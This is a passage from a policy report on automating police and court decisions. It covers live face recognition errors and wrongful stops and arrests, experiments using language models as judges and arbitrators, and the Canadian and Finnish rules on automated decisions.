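Longer watchlists also produce more false alerts, because each added face is one more that a passer-by might resemble. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. It found one false match per 60,000 faces scanned with 1,000 people on the list, and one per 6,000 with 10,000 people. The Met's lists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025. The error rate on the street was lower than in the test, with one false alert per 33,435 faces from January to early September 2024, a period that ended shortly after the force raised its threshold.

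### Errors and race

The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by gender or race, either in how often the software recognised people on the list or in how often it wrongly flagged others. The claimants in the High Court case did not dispute this finding.

On the street, however, eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2025 annual report involved black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but significance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5.5% of the time. If a quarter were black, the figure would be about 0.04%, making chance a poor explanation. The watchlist could also be the cause, since black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone on a list that includes many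 black people.

Some British systems have done worse in tests than the Met's. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The regulator learned in late 2025 of "historical bias" in the software that forces across the UK used to search the Police National Database. Its deputy commissioner complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

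The government says a replacement for these database searches has passed independent tests and will be available to police from 2027. The regulator's audit of five forces also suggests that retrospective use needs more attention. The forces complied better with data protection rules in live use than in retrospective use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

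### What the officer adds

In February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, after a face recognition camera near London Bridge flagged him. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson serious injuries.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after checking the police record on his brother and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* reports that the stop lasted almost 30 minutes and that he had shown several identity documents.

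Comparing the two photographs could raise doubts, but it couldn't settle who Thompson was, because he looked like his brother. A false match this convincing gets past a strict threshold. The officers needed information from outside the match, much as a Dutch parking officer has to visit a car to see whether someone is unloading it.

The Met's figures suggest that this is common. Of the 12 false alerts in 2025, four led to no contact with the person. In the other eight, officers approached someone who wasn't on the list. None of the 12 ended in an arrest, so officers did correct the software's mistakes, but usually only after approaching an innocent person.

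### The 2026 ruling and the planned law

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on similar grounds.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. It held that the Met's policy, revised in September 2024, had clear enough rules. The force may use live face recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and infrastructure, or when it has specific intelligence that a wanted person will be at the location. A senior officer must authorise each deployment and consider whether it is proportionate.

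The ruling doesn't establish that the technology is a good idea or that a particular stop was justified. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had broken its equality duty (High Court, *Press Summary*, 2026). *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) describes the challenge as narrow and says it left significant questions unanswered.

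The government has since promised a specific law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announced an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias. If a police force broke the rules, the watchdog could ask a court to stop the force from using the technology.

Police would also have to believe that wanted people could be in an area before using face recognition there. This requirement is meant to protect privacy, but it should also reduce the share of wrong alerts, for the reason the rail trial illustrates. None of the announced measures would expressly require an officer to review every alert, though the code could still do so. For now, the UK's rule on sensitive data generally prevents police from fully automating a harmful decision based on face recognition.

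### Months in jail after a database search

On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Prosecutors in North Dakota had charged her with fraud and theft after a face recognition program picked her out of billions of photographs taken from the internet. She had never been to North Dakota. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, reports that she spent more than five months in jails in the two states, until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

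The software's manufacturer says that trained police must independently corroborate a match. Police could have done that here by finding out where Lipps was at the time of the fraud. She had proof that she was in Tennessee, and Vagle argues that an investigation before the arrest would easily have found it. It isn't clear how much the police checked. They admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, and changed their AI policies.

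A detective who compares Lipps's photograph with the bank's images and finds them similar hasn't corroborated the match. The software flagged her because she looked similar, so an innocent person it flags will often look like a match to the detective too. Corroboration has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on her appearance, such as phone records, a work schedule or a fingerprint at the scene.

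*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) counts at least three cases reported within a year, including this one, in which someone spent months in jail after a wrong match. Vagle cites further wrongful arrests in New York and Orlando. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police made and how many wrong matches they rejected. But the cases do show that a rule requiring corroboration is not enough if officers can get an arrest warrant without following it.

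### Suspicion made by software

Laperruque calls it "synthetic suspicion" when AI creates the justification for a police action. Police normally need evidence that connects a person with wrongdoing. He argues that if a match is enough to detain someone, the software replaces both that evidence and the officer's judgement.

His most extreme example is Mobile Fortify, an app that US immigration officers use to scan faces. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic member of Congress, said officials had told his committee that they treat an apparent match as "definitive". An officer could then ignore a birth certificate showing US citizenship. If that account is correct, the officer makes the arrest but isn't meaningfully involved in deciding who the person is.

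The Met's rules are very different. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley says that trained officers review every alert and that the technology "never replaces professional judgement". The police already have a reason to look for the people on the watchlist, so a correct alert only helps find them. But for someone wrongly matched, like Thompson, the software creates the suspicion, since the officers have no other reason to stop them.

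The police also point out that live face recognition has led to more than 2,100 arrests and more than 1,400 charges or cautions in London since the start of 2024. Of the arrests, 24% were for offences involving violence against women and girls. Some of the people arrested might have hurt someone else if the police hadn't found them. The Met also reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area compared with the previous year, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of other changes.

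These benefits strongly support using the cameras where wanted people are likely to be. They don't weaken the case for the officer's check, because the Met made all of those arrests with the check in place.

### Why a stop is not a routine decision

The most common decision live face recognition software makes is to leave someone alone. It does this millions of times a year without human review, and in the 2020 case the Court of Appeal considered it crucial that the data of people left alone was deleted immediately. Having an officer inspect each face would be slower and would invade people's privacy more.

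Stopping someone after an alert is also a repeated decision, and a fixed rule, such as stopping everyone who scores above 0.64, could easily govern it. But the score measures how closely two faces resemble each other and doesn't establish who the person is. An officer often has to speak to the person to find out, and then decide how to respond to a missing teenager, a frightened victim or a man who may have a knife.

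Removing the officer's check would also save very little work. Between 11 September and 31 December 2024, the Met's system generated 453 alerts, or about four a day. Officers have to be there anyway to approach people, and comparing two photographs first takes them little time.

The strongest objection to relying on later review is that it comes too late to undo some harms. A city can refund a wrongful parking fine with interest, but Thompson says he is still scared that the cameras will misidentify him again, even though the Met agreed to pay him a settlement. Lipps had to rely on donations to travel on after her release, and another man told reporters that he lost his home and his job because of a mistaken match by police in Jacksonville, Florida. A court can award money for such losses, and a police force can use the case to correct its watchlist or threshold, but neither can give back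 the time in custody.

Later review may not happen if the person doesn't know about the match. Laperruque writes that American police have hidden the role of face recognition from courts and defendants for years. A defendant who believes a witness identified them has no reason to ask how often the software is wrong.

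## Language models as judges and arbitrators

A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Unlike a camera or a risk score, it can read both sides' arguments in a lawsuit and write a ruling that explains who should win. Avery (2026) notes that Colin Birss, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, spoke publicly in 2023 about using such a tool to help draft judgments. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges now use AI in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by the law professor Eric Posner.

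In experiments, the best models applied clear legal rules more reliably than human judges did. Whether a model should decide a case alone is still an open question, because the losing party may be entitled to more than a correct result.

### Two experiments with federal judges

Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran gave language models legal problems that other researchers had given to American federal judges.

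The first was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question). A judge who strictly followed the law would consider only the precedent. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, report that sympathy influenced the 31 human judges, while precedent strongly affected OpenAI's GPT-4o and sympathy did not. Law students who had taken the same test behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make GPT-4o act more like the human judges, but none worked.

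The second problem was about a car accident. Suppose two people from Nebraska crash in Kansas and one sues the other in a third state. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. In Wyoming, a fixed rule requires the judge to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Kansas. In South Dakota, the judge must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is probably Nebraska because both people live there. The South Dakota test is a standard, which leaves the judge more discretion than a rule.

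Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave this problem to 61 federal judges, who each had 50 minutes. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which side seemed more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. Sympathy had no measurable effect this time, although in a 2023 summary Spamann and Klerman reported some bias towards the person suing. Judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to apply the place-of-accident rule instead.

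Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*, published in January 2026. They counted any departure from the applicable law as an error. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version, under the rule or the standard, but some of the other models did.

The result is impressive, but the task was narrow. A federal judge would normally have a law clerk research a technical question like this, and nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. The original study had also been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training.

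Here too, it is debatable what counts as an error. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. In his lecture, Posner noted that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

### When the wording or the model changes

A court also needs a model to give the same answer when someone describes the same facts differently. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer started a debate about using models to find the ordinary meaning of words, though it didn't decide the case.

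Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions of this kind in *Not ready for the bench*. They found that changing a question's format could produce a very different answer, and that the answers often didn't match those of ordinary people. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) also criticises the results that supporters report as brittle. Both works predate the strongest models now available, which may be more stable.

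These findings are compatible with GPT-5's perfect score. In the accident case, the law specified which facts mattered. No rule determines whether a trampoline is landscaping, so how someone asks can more easily affect the model's answer.

Models can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party rather than ruling on a case, but a court that used one of them might also be adopting a particular view of what contracts are for.

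Agreement with human judges is an incomplete test for choosing between models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This suggests that models could reduce differences between judges, but it is weaker evidence that the sentences were right. If three judges would impose two, four and nine years for the same crime, a model that picks five matches their average exactly, even though the judge who chose two years may have noticed something important.

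### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested whether a language model could help. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani rulings and statutes, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

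- judges who received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it
- judges who received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- judges who took the general course but didn't receive JudgeGPT.

The specific training roughly quadrupled use of the tool compared with the general course. The researchers had data on resolved cases only for whole districts, so they compared districts with different shares of judges who had received both the tool and the training. A district with a typical share of these judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

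Appeals fell slightly and the quality of the writing rose slightly, which suggests that the faster work did not make rulings worse. The researchers also found little evidence that gender or religious bias changed. They estimate that the tool saved the courts at least $10 for every dollar spent.

Appeal rates have the same weakness as objection rates for German payment orders, because someone who can't afford a lawyer may accept a wrong ruling. Still, a serious drop in quality would probably have shown up in at least one of the measures.

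The trial tested AI-assisted decisions, so it can't show how JudgeGPT would perform alone. Judges mainly used it to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts. Their training steered them towards tasks such as summarising and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to detect.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Language models have a larger role in private arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a major provider of this service, launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. It handles two-party cases without live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. The AAA trained it on arbitrators' past decisions in construction cases and refined it with help from experts.

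Suppose a roofing company claims $40,000 from a hotel for unpaid work, and the hotel says the roof leaks. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the case would go through these steps:

1. Both sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and each side checks the summary and corrects any mistakes.
2. The AI writes an overview of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. Both sides can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
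3. The arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. The AI then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and issues the final version.

The hotel can therefore object if the AI overlooks its photographs of the leak. But neither side sees the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so the hotel won't know whether the arbitrator changed a draft that was in its favour or changed nothing.

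The human role in the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator looks somewhat larger now than at launch. In the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, the human arbitrator steps in only after the AI has analysed the evidence, applied the law and drafted an award. In the current description, the human arbitrator can influence the analysis before the AI drafts an award. The AAA may have changed the process or just described it in more detail. In both versions, the human arbitrator makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

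AAA reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It doesn't report how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded in a draft, which would be a better measure of their involvement. An arbitrator who approves every draft could be in the same position as Clara, the hypothetical officer who never overrode her machine. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* describes plans to extend the service in 2026 to other industries and larger claims, for which mistakes in the draft could be harder to find.

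AAA also offers a simulator, powered by the same AI, that can be used before anyone files a claim to model how an arbitrator might see the dispute. This could help the hotel decide whether to settle. It could also let a party test several wordings of its argument and submit the one that gets the most favorable result. The simulator's results aren't binding, but if small changes in wording affect them, a company with time to experiment would have an advantage.

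Courts have started to consider how much arbitrators may rely on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. The article adds that overreliance is hard to detect when an award contains no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases.

### Does any state let a model decide alone?

No state appears to let a language model decide disputed small claims without a person involved, although some descriptions suggest otherwise. *AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024) refers to the first "automated adjudicators" in numerous courts around the world, but that term can also cover programs that check forms or draft documents.

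The best-known example is probably Estonia. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the country was planning a "robot judge" for claims of up to €7,000. People still cite the story, but Estonia's justice ministry later denied developing one. Chesterman (2022) describes a Chinese court's avatar judge, but an avatar does not necessarily decide cases.

Germany automates payment orders because the debtor hasn't yet disputed the claim, and Spain requires a judge to validate any ruling that software drafts. A model that decided disputed claims alone would go further than either system.

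### A hearing by someone who understands

Suppose Marta sues her former landlord over a €900 deposit and loses. One argument against an AI judge is that she was entitled to a hearing by someone who could understand her, even if a machine would have reached the same result. On this view, a model only processes symbols and can't grasp what it means to lose €900 or be accused of lying. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* makes a philosophical argument along these lines.

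Posner adds a more practical concern. A model can give Marta plausible reasons for the decision, but it isn't clear that those reasons produced it. If they didn't, she can't effectively challenge the decision by rebutting them.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gave the best-known reply in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should assess an AI judge by its output. Evaluators could read opinions by humans and by a machine without knowing which was which. If the machine's opinions were at least as persuasive, how it produced them wouldn't matter. Marta can't see how a human judge reaches a decision either, and a judge with 40 cases that day may have barely read her letter.

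Judges also have trouble explaining themselves. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, the law professor Courtney Cox argues that the debate about a right to a human decision has overlooked judges' own uncertainty about what they ought to do (Frazier and Cox, 2026).

Volokh's reply is a good answer to the claim that only a being with an inner life can judge, but it is a weaker test of whether Marta got a fair decision, because a persuasive opinion can be based on the wrong facts. If the opinion gives the wrong date for the return of her keys, Marta will notice, but evaluators who read only the opinion won't. She needs a chance to correct the record before the ruling, and a machine could give her that chance too.

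### The power to depart from a rule

Another argument is that judging sometimes requires setting a rule aside. Marta may have missed a deadline because she was in hospital, or the lease may contain a clause that makes no sense in her situation. A judge may have the power to make an exception, but must also recognise when one is justified.

The experiments support this concern. Sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes case, even when it was instructed to act more like a human judge. In other tests, with about 50,000 decisions by people and three older models, people balanced the law against fairness, while the models largely applied whichever of the two they were told to follow and ignored the other. Prompting the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat more flexible, but they remained far more rigid than people.

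But judges can also misuse the power to make exceptions. In the war crimes experiment, the judges were more lenient towards a defendant whom the materials portrayed as likeable, although likeability was legally irrelevant. If Marta is nervous and her landlord is charming, she might prefer a judge who isn't influenced by how likeable each of them seems.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision rather than a general right to a human one. The system would have to predict accurately, and its designers would also have to build in fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment. Marta could then complain that the system was badly designed, for example because it treated tenants without lawyers worse, but not merely that it was a machine.

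Huq's argument shows that human discretion isn't automatically fairer, but it doesn't remove the need for exceptions in cases that the system's designers didn't foresee. A court could handle some of these cases by letting people like Marta ask a judge for an exception. This would help Marta only if she knew that exceptions were possible, because the judge would see only the cases in which someone asked.

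### An officer who answers for the decision

Judges have authority because a government, parliament or electorate gave it to them under the law. Higher courts can correct them, and in serious cases they can be removed from office. Posner stresses that this institutional structure would be hard to reproduce for a machine. Even when a case could go either way, he said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin".

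Using a commercial model would also give its developer some influence over the court. The contract experiment showed how much the choice of model can matter, and developers keep changing their models. *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* cites OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 as a warning to courts that build tools on models they don't control. Martin (2026) proposes in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing models. That would help judges choose a model, but it wouldn't make the model accountable for a ruling.

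Supporters of AI arbitration reply that the parties can provide the authority themselves. They argue that if two construction companies can choose a retired engineer to settle their dispute, they should be able to choose a machine. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) go furthest in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*. They have an obvious interest in promoting their own product, Arbitrus, which automates the whole arbitration. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost from $100,000 to $10,000.

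American law may allow language models to act as arbitrators. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define an arbitrator, and it lets courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds. It is still uncertain whether the act protects an award that no human made. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) discusses AI-generated awards under the act.

Consent is a good argument for AI arbitration when two companies negotiate a contract and understand what they are choosing. It is much weaker if Marta's lease includes an AI arbitration clause and every other landlord in town uses the same one. It doesn't help in criminal cases, because a defendant can't choose whether the state prosecutes them. The English rail cases also showed that agreeing to a procedure doesn't make it lawful.

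A legislature could instead authorise a system and name an official to answer for it. The official could explain why the court uses that model and order a correction if the model keeps making the same mistake. Marta might still find this unsatisfying, because the official would be responsible for thousands of rulings without having decided hers.

### The cost of waiting for a judge

All three arguments compare a machine with a judge who has time for the case. For many people, the alternative to a machine is a long wait for a judge. If Marta needs the €900 to pay the deposit on her next flat, a careful ruling in three years may be worth less to her than an imperfect one next week. Some people give up before they see a judge, and their cases don't appear in any comparison of human and machine errors.

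A court could therefore let a model give a quick first ruling and allow either side to take the case to a judge. How much time this saves depends on how many people ask for a judge. If a court receives 1,000 claims and the losing side asks for a judge in 200 of them, judges have 800 fewer cases to hear. If almost everyone who loses asks, the model has only added a step. If few ask because the form is confusing, the court saves a lot of time but leaves wrong rulings in place.

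Delay is also an argument for giving judges better tools. The trial in Pakistan increased the number of resolved cases by 6.3% without taking decisions away from judges. That increase would hardly clear a backlog of more than two million cases, though, so a country with very few judges has more reason to consider quick machine rulings than one that could hire more.

### Judges as overseers

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. The act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain human. Little research directly examines how well judges oversee such AI. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other officials, or of judges using other kinds of tools.

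The AI Act requires the companies that provide high-risk systems to help users stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this doesn't adequately address two other causes of the bias, the design of the system and the conditions in which people use it. A judge who knows that drafts can be wrong may still miss an error because there are 30 more to read that morning. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that technical standards under the act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

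Ben Green is more pessimistic about human oversight in general. In a 2022 study of 41 policies that require it for government algorithms, he concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also warned that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. The results from Pakistan are more encouraging about training, which changed the tasks judges gave to JudgeGPT. But the researchers measured what judges used the tool for, not how many of its mistakes they caught.

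At least one American federal judge has issued an order without catching citations that AI had made up. The order blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations hadn't influenced the decision. Someone can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, but it is much harder to find out afterwards whether a judge would have reached the same decision without the AI's draft.

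## Which decisions could run without a person checking each one

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a judge who signed a machine's draft really made the decision, and the same goes for an officer who approved a parking fine. It is easier to examine the decision itself and ask whether it follows a fixed rule, where the facts come from and what an error would do. The eight cases differ widely in these respects:

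| Case | Rule or judgment | Source of the facts | Adverse or favourable | Reversible? | Where the person stands | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated court acts, Spain | Rule | The court's own files | Mostly neutral | Yes, staff can cancel them | Absent, but can step in | Some documentation is not public |
| Payment orders, Germany | Rule | The creditor's claim and the debtor's silence | Adverse | Easily at first, rarely once final | A judge hears disputed claims | Nobody checks consumer contracts if the debtor stays silent |
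| Online convictions, England and Wales | Rule | The defendant's plea | Adverse | Yes, by a court | Absent unless someone asks | Apparently never used; a related procedure produced over 74,000 unlawful prosecutions |
| Phone and seatbelt cameras, Australia | Mostly rule | A photograph | Adverse | Yes, by refund | Checks every flag | Most flags did not justify a fine |
| Traffic and parking fines, Netherlands | Rule | Photographs and registers | Adverse | Yes, by refund | Approves every fine | More than one in ten parking fines is probably wrong |
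| Release before trial, United States | Judgment, except for Kentucky's automatic release | Criminal record and current charge | Both | Time in jail is not | A judge decides most cases | One formula was harsher than the judges |
| Face recognition stops, London | Judgment | A camera image and a watchlist | Adverse | No | Checks every alert | Officers stopped innocent people |
| Language models as judges | Judgment | The parties' documents | Adverse for the loser | Sometimes, on appeal | Signs the ruling | Invented citations ended up in a court order |

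The first three procedures already work without a person in ordinary cases, or legally could. Each applies a rule to something a party has submitted or a court has on file. None requires interpreting an image or predicting what someone will do.

Having a person check every case doesn't guarantee that a procedure works well. Australian reviewers stopped millions of fines that the evidence didn't support, but Dutch officers approved all of the wrong parking fines. The failures suggest eight conditions for dropping the check. Conditions drawn from these cases will fit them, so two other programmes, record clearing in the United States and Robodebt in Australia, provide a fairer test.

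### The rule, the facts and the law

A program should decide alone only if the law sets a fixed rule, such as the interest rate limit that keeps expensive consumer loans out of Germany's payment order procedure. Such a rule would be much harder to write for unfair contract terms, because fairness depends on the rest of the contract and the circumstances in which the parties signed it.

The rule must also depend on **facts the system can observe**. Dutch law has fixed rules for both speeding and paid parking. A speed camera records nearly everything that matters under the speeding rule, but a scan car can't detect that Noor is upstairs with a box. A city could require drivers to register in an app before unloading, but people without the app would lose an exemption they have now.

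The third condition is **legal authority** to make the particular decision using the particular procedure. The English rail prosecutions and the seatbelt fines in Canberra both lacked it. British data protection law no longer requires a specific law for most automated police decisions. Passing one would still be useful, because someone would have to write down which offences the program covers before it issues any fines.

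### Doubtful cases and objections

A system should send uncertain cases to a person. German court staff already deal with payment order applications that the computer can't process, and an online plea form could send Leila to a magistrate if she reported a broken ticket machine. But this works only when the system can detect the uncertainty, for example from a low score or an empty field, so it wouldn't help Noor.

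**No penalty or surcharge should apply while an objection is open.** Most of the Dutch municipalities surveyed made drivers pay a parking fine before anyone had ruled on their objection. If payment can wait, some people might object just to delay it. An agency could limit this by pausing the deadline and restarting it if the objection fails, so that objecting gains the driver a few weeks but no discount. Pausing the deadline doesn't help people who never open the letter.

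This condition also helps explain why fines are easier to automate than stops or detention, which nobody can put on hold while someone looks into an objection.

To object, people need **notice that includes the evidence**. If Noor's letter included the photograph and the time, she could see at once that the car had passed while she was unloading. The notice should also make clear that a machine made the decision, so that people know they can question the machine's result.

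People then need **an easy route to a person who can look beyond the data**. Shaun Thompson's passport established his identity when comparing two photographs could not, and many Western Australian drivers got their seatbelt fines overturned by asking for a review. The Dutch data protection authority advises reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

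The last condition is **a named official who answers for the system** and has the power to switch it off and correct past decisions. When Queensland's program wrongly doubled drivers' demerit points, one driver's complaint could not have corrected the other cases. An official responsible for the whole program could have ordered a search for them.

### Canada: more impact, more human involvement

In Canada, the human involvement required depends on a system's risks, including the harm a decision could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must assess a system before using it and assign it to one of four impact levels. In the April 2023 version, systems at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must be involved at specific points and make the final decision.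 The effects of a Level II decision are likely to be short-term and reversible, while those of a Level III decision can be ongoing and hard to reverse.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between the levels. The draft also proposed that people should be able to override decisions at the lower levels, and that ways to challenge a decision should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". The final wording may differ. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, still describes a human making the final decision at the top two levels, but it cites the directive's 2023 text.

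The level comes from a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, Level III starts at 51% of the maximum. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, and the one about the type of decision at most eight. A system with the highest score on both would therefore have only 36%, which is Level II, unless it also scored points for its data, technology or other risks. Most harmful systems probably would, but the scoring doesn't guarantee a human decision-maker for very harmful decisions.

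Investigators at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police, use a program called Griffeye to sort seized images and videos so that they can find victims of child sexual abuse more quickly. One case can involve millions of files. In the RCMP's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the program scored 39 points, which placed it at Level II. That level didn't require direct human involvement.

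The RCMP keeps a person in charge of the final decision, even though its low score makes that check optional. But the check helped produce the low score, because the RCMP rated the effects on people's rights as minimal on the grounds that the software only assisted that person. If the RCMP wanted to remove the investigator, it would need to answer the questions again as if nobody were there to correct the software.

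### Does the Canadian directive cover police and courts?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal police in principle, but not provincial or city forces. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of federal institutions covered at about 97 and lists opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The directive does not cover national security systems. It also appears not to cover judges' rulings, because it concerns administrative decisions by officials.

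Police tools that only advise officers used to fall outside the directive more easily. According to a draft government review reported in The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, the directive wouldn't have covered police use of the face-matching tool Clearview AI because the tool didn't make decisions. The 2023 text also covers assessments related to a decision, and the guide gives the example of face recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny.

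The directive doesn't cover programs that only perform calculations or apply simple legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Decisions of this kind are often the easiest to automate, but they can still go wrong on a large scale, as happened with demerit points in Queensland. A department that relied on this exclusion would still need someone to check the program against the law.

In 2024 the government also considered a proposal to define unacceptable uses in a separate directive. One example in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was police action based only on a person's predicted probability of crime.

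### Finland: no judgement, no learning

Finnish law lets an authority automate an administrative decision if the case needs no individual assessment, or if someone has already exercised the necessary discretion. Parliament approved these general rules in February 2023, and they took effect on 1 May. In a presentation on the bill, Hirvonen (2023) described its scope as limited to rule-based automation. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says it doesn't use learning AI to make automated decisions.

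The Finnish scheme includes several of the eight conditions. Finland's Legal Register Centre, a justice ministry agency, sends a case to a person if the case doesn't meet the conditions for automation. It tells people when a machine has decided their case and lets them ask for a review of a negative decision. According to Hirvonen, the bill didn't allow the authority to automate its handling of these requests. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes its decisions to introduce automated procedures.

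Finnish Customs goes further. It doesn't automate sanctions, and staff manually check some of the cases suitable for automation, chosen partly at random and partly by risk. Through these checks, Customs can find errors that nobody has complained about.

The 2023 rules are in the Administrative Procedure Act, which already excluded courts' judicial work and criminal and police investigations, and still does. Police might still be able to use the rules for administrative work such as permits, but the rules give no general permission to automate criminal fines or convictions.

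The two countries would treat some decisions very differently:

| Decision | Canada's approach | Finland's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Software judges whether a driver is holding a phone | Possible at Level I or II | Not possible with a learned system |
| A program refuses a permit because a form arrived late | Probably outside the directive if the deadline is clear | Possible if the law leaves no room for judgement |
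| Software scores someone as too risky to release | A person would probably have to decide | Not possible without individual assessment |

These comparisons are hypothetical because neither scheme covers the courts and other laws could also apply. Finland's test is easier to use before anyone has measured a system's errors, because it depends on what the law requires. Canada's test gives more weight to harm, but it relies on a department to estimate that harm accurately.

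Finland's approach also has a gap. PRH doesn't count a decision as automated if the computer drafts it and an officer handles the case, even though the officer might approve nearly every draft without much thought. The GDPR's test of meaningful involvement could then matter more than the new Finnish rules.

Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko read all the statements that organisations and individuals submitted while Finland was drafting the law. *Empowering Citizens*, a university press release reposted by India Education Diary, reports their concern that efforts to digitalise public administration overlook ordinary citizens and turn them into "quality controllers". Random checks by staff reduce the burden on citizens, because the agency then also looks for its own mistakes.

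### Clearing criminal records automatically

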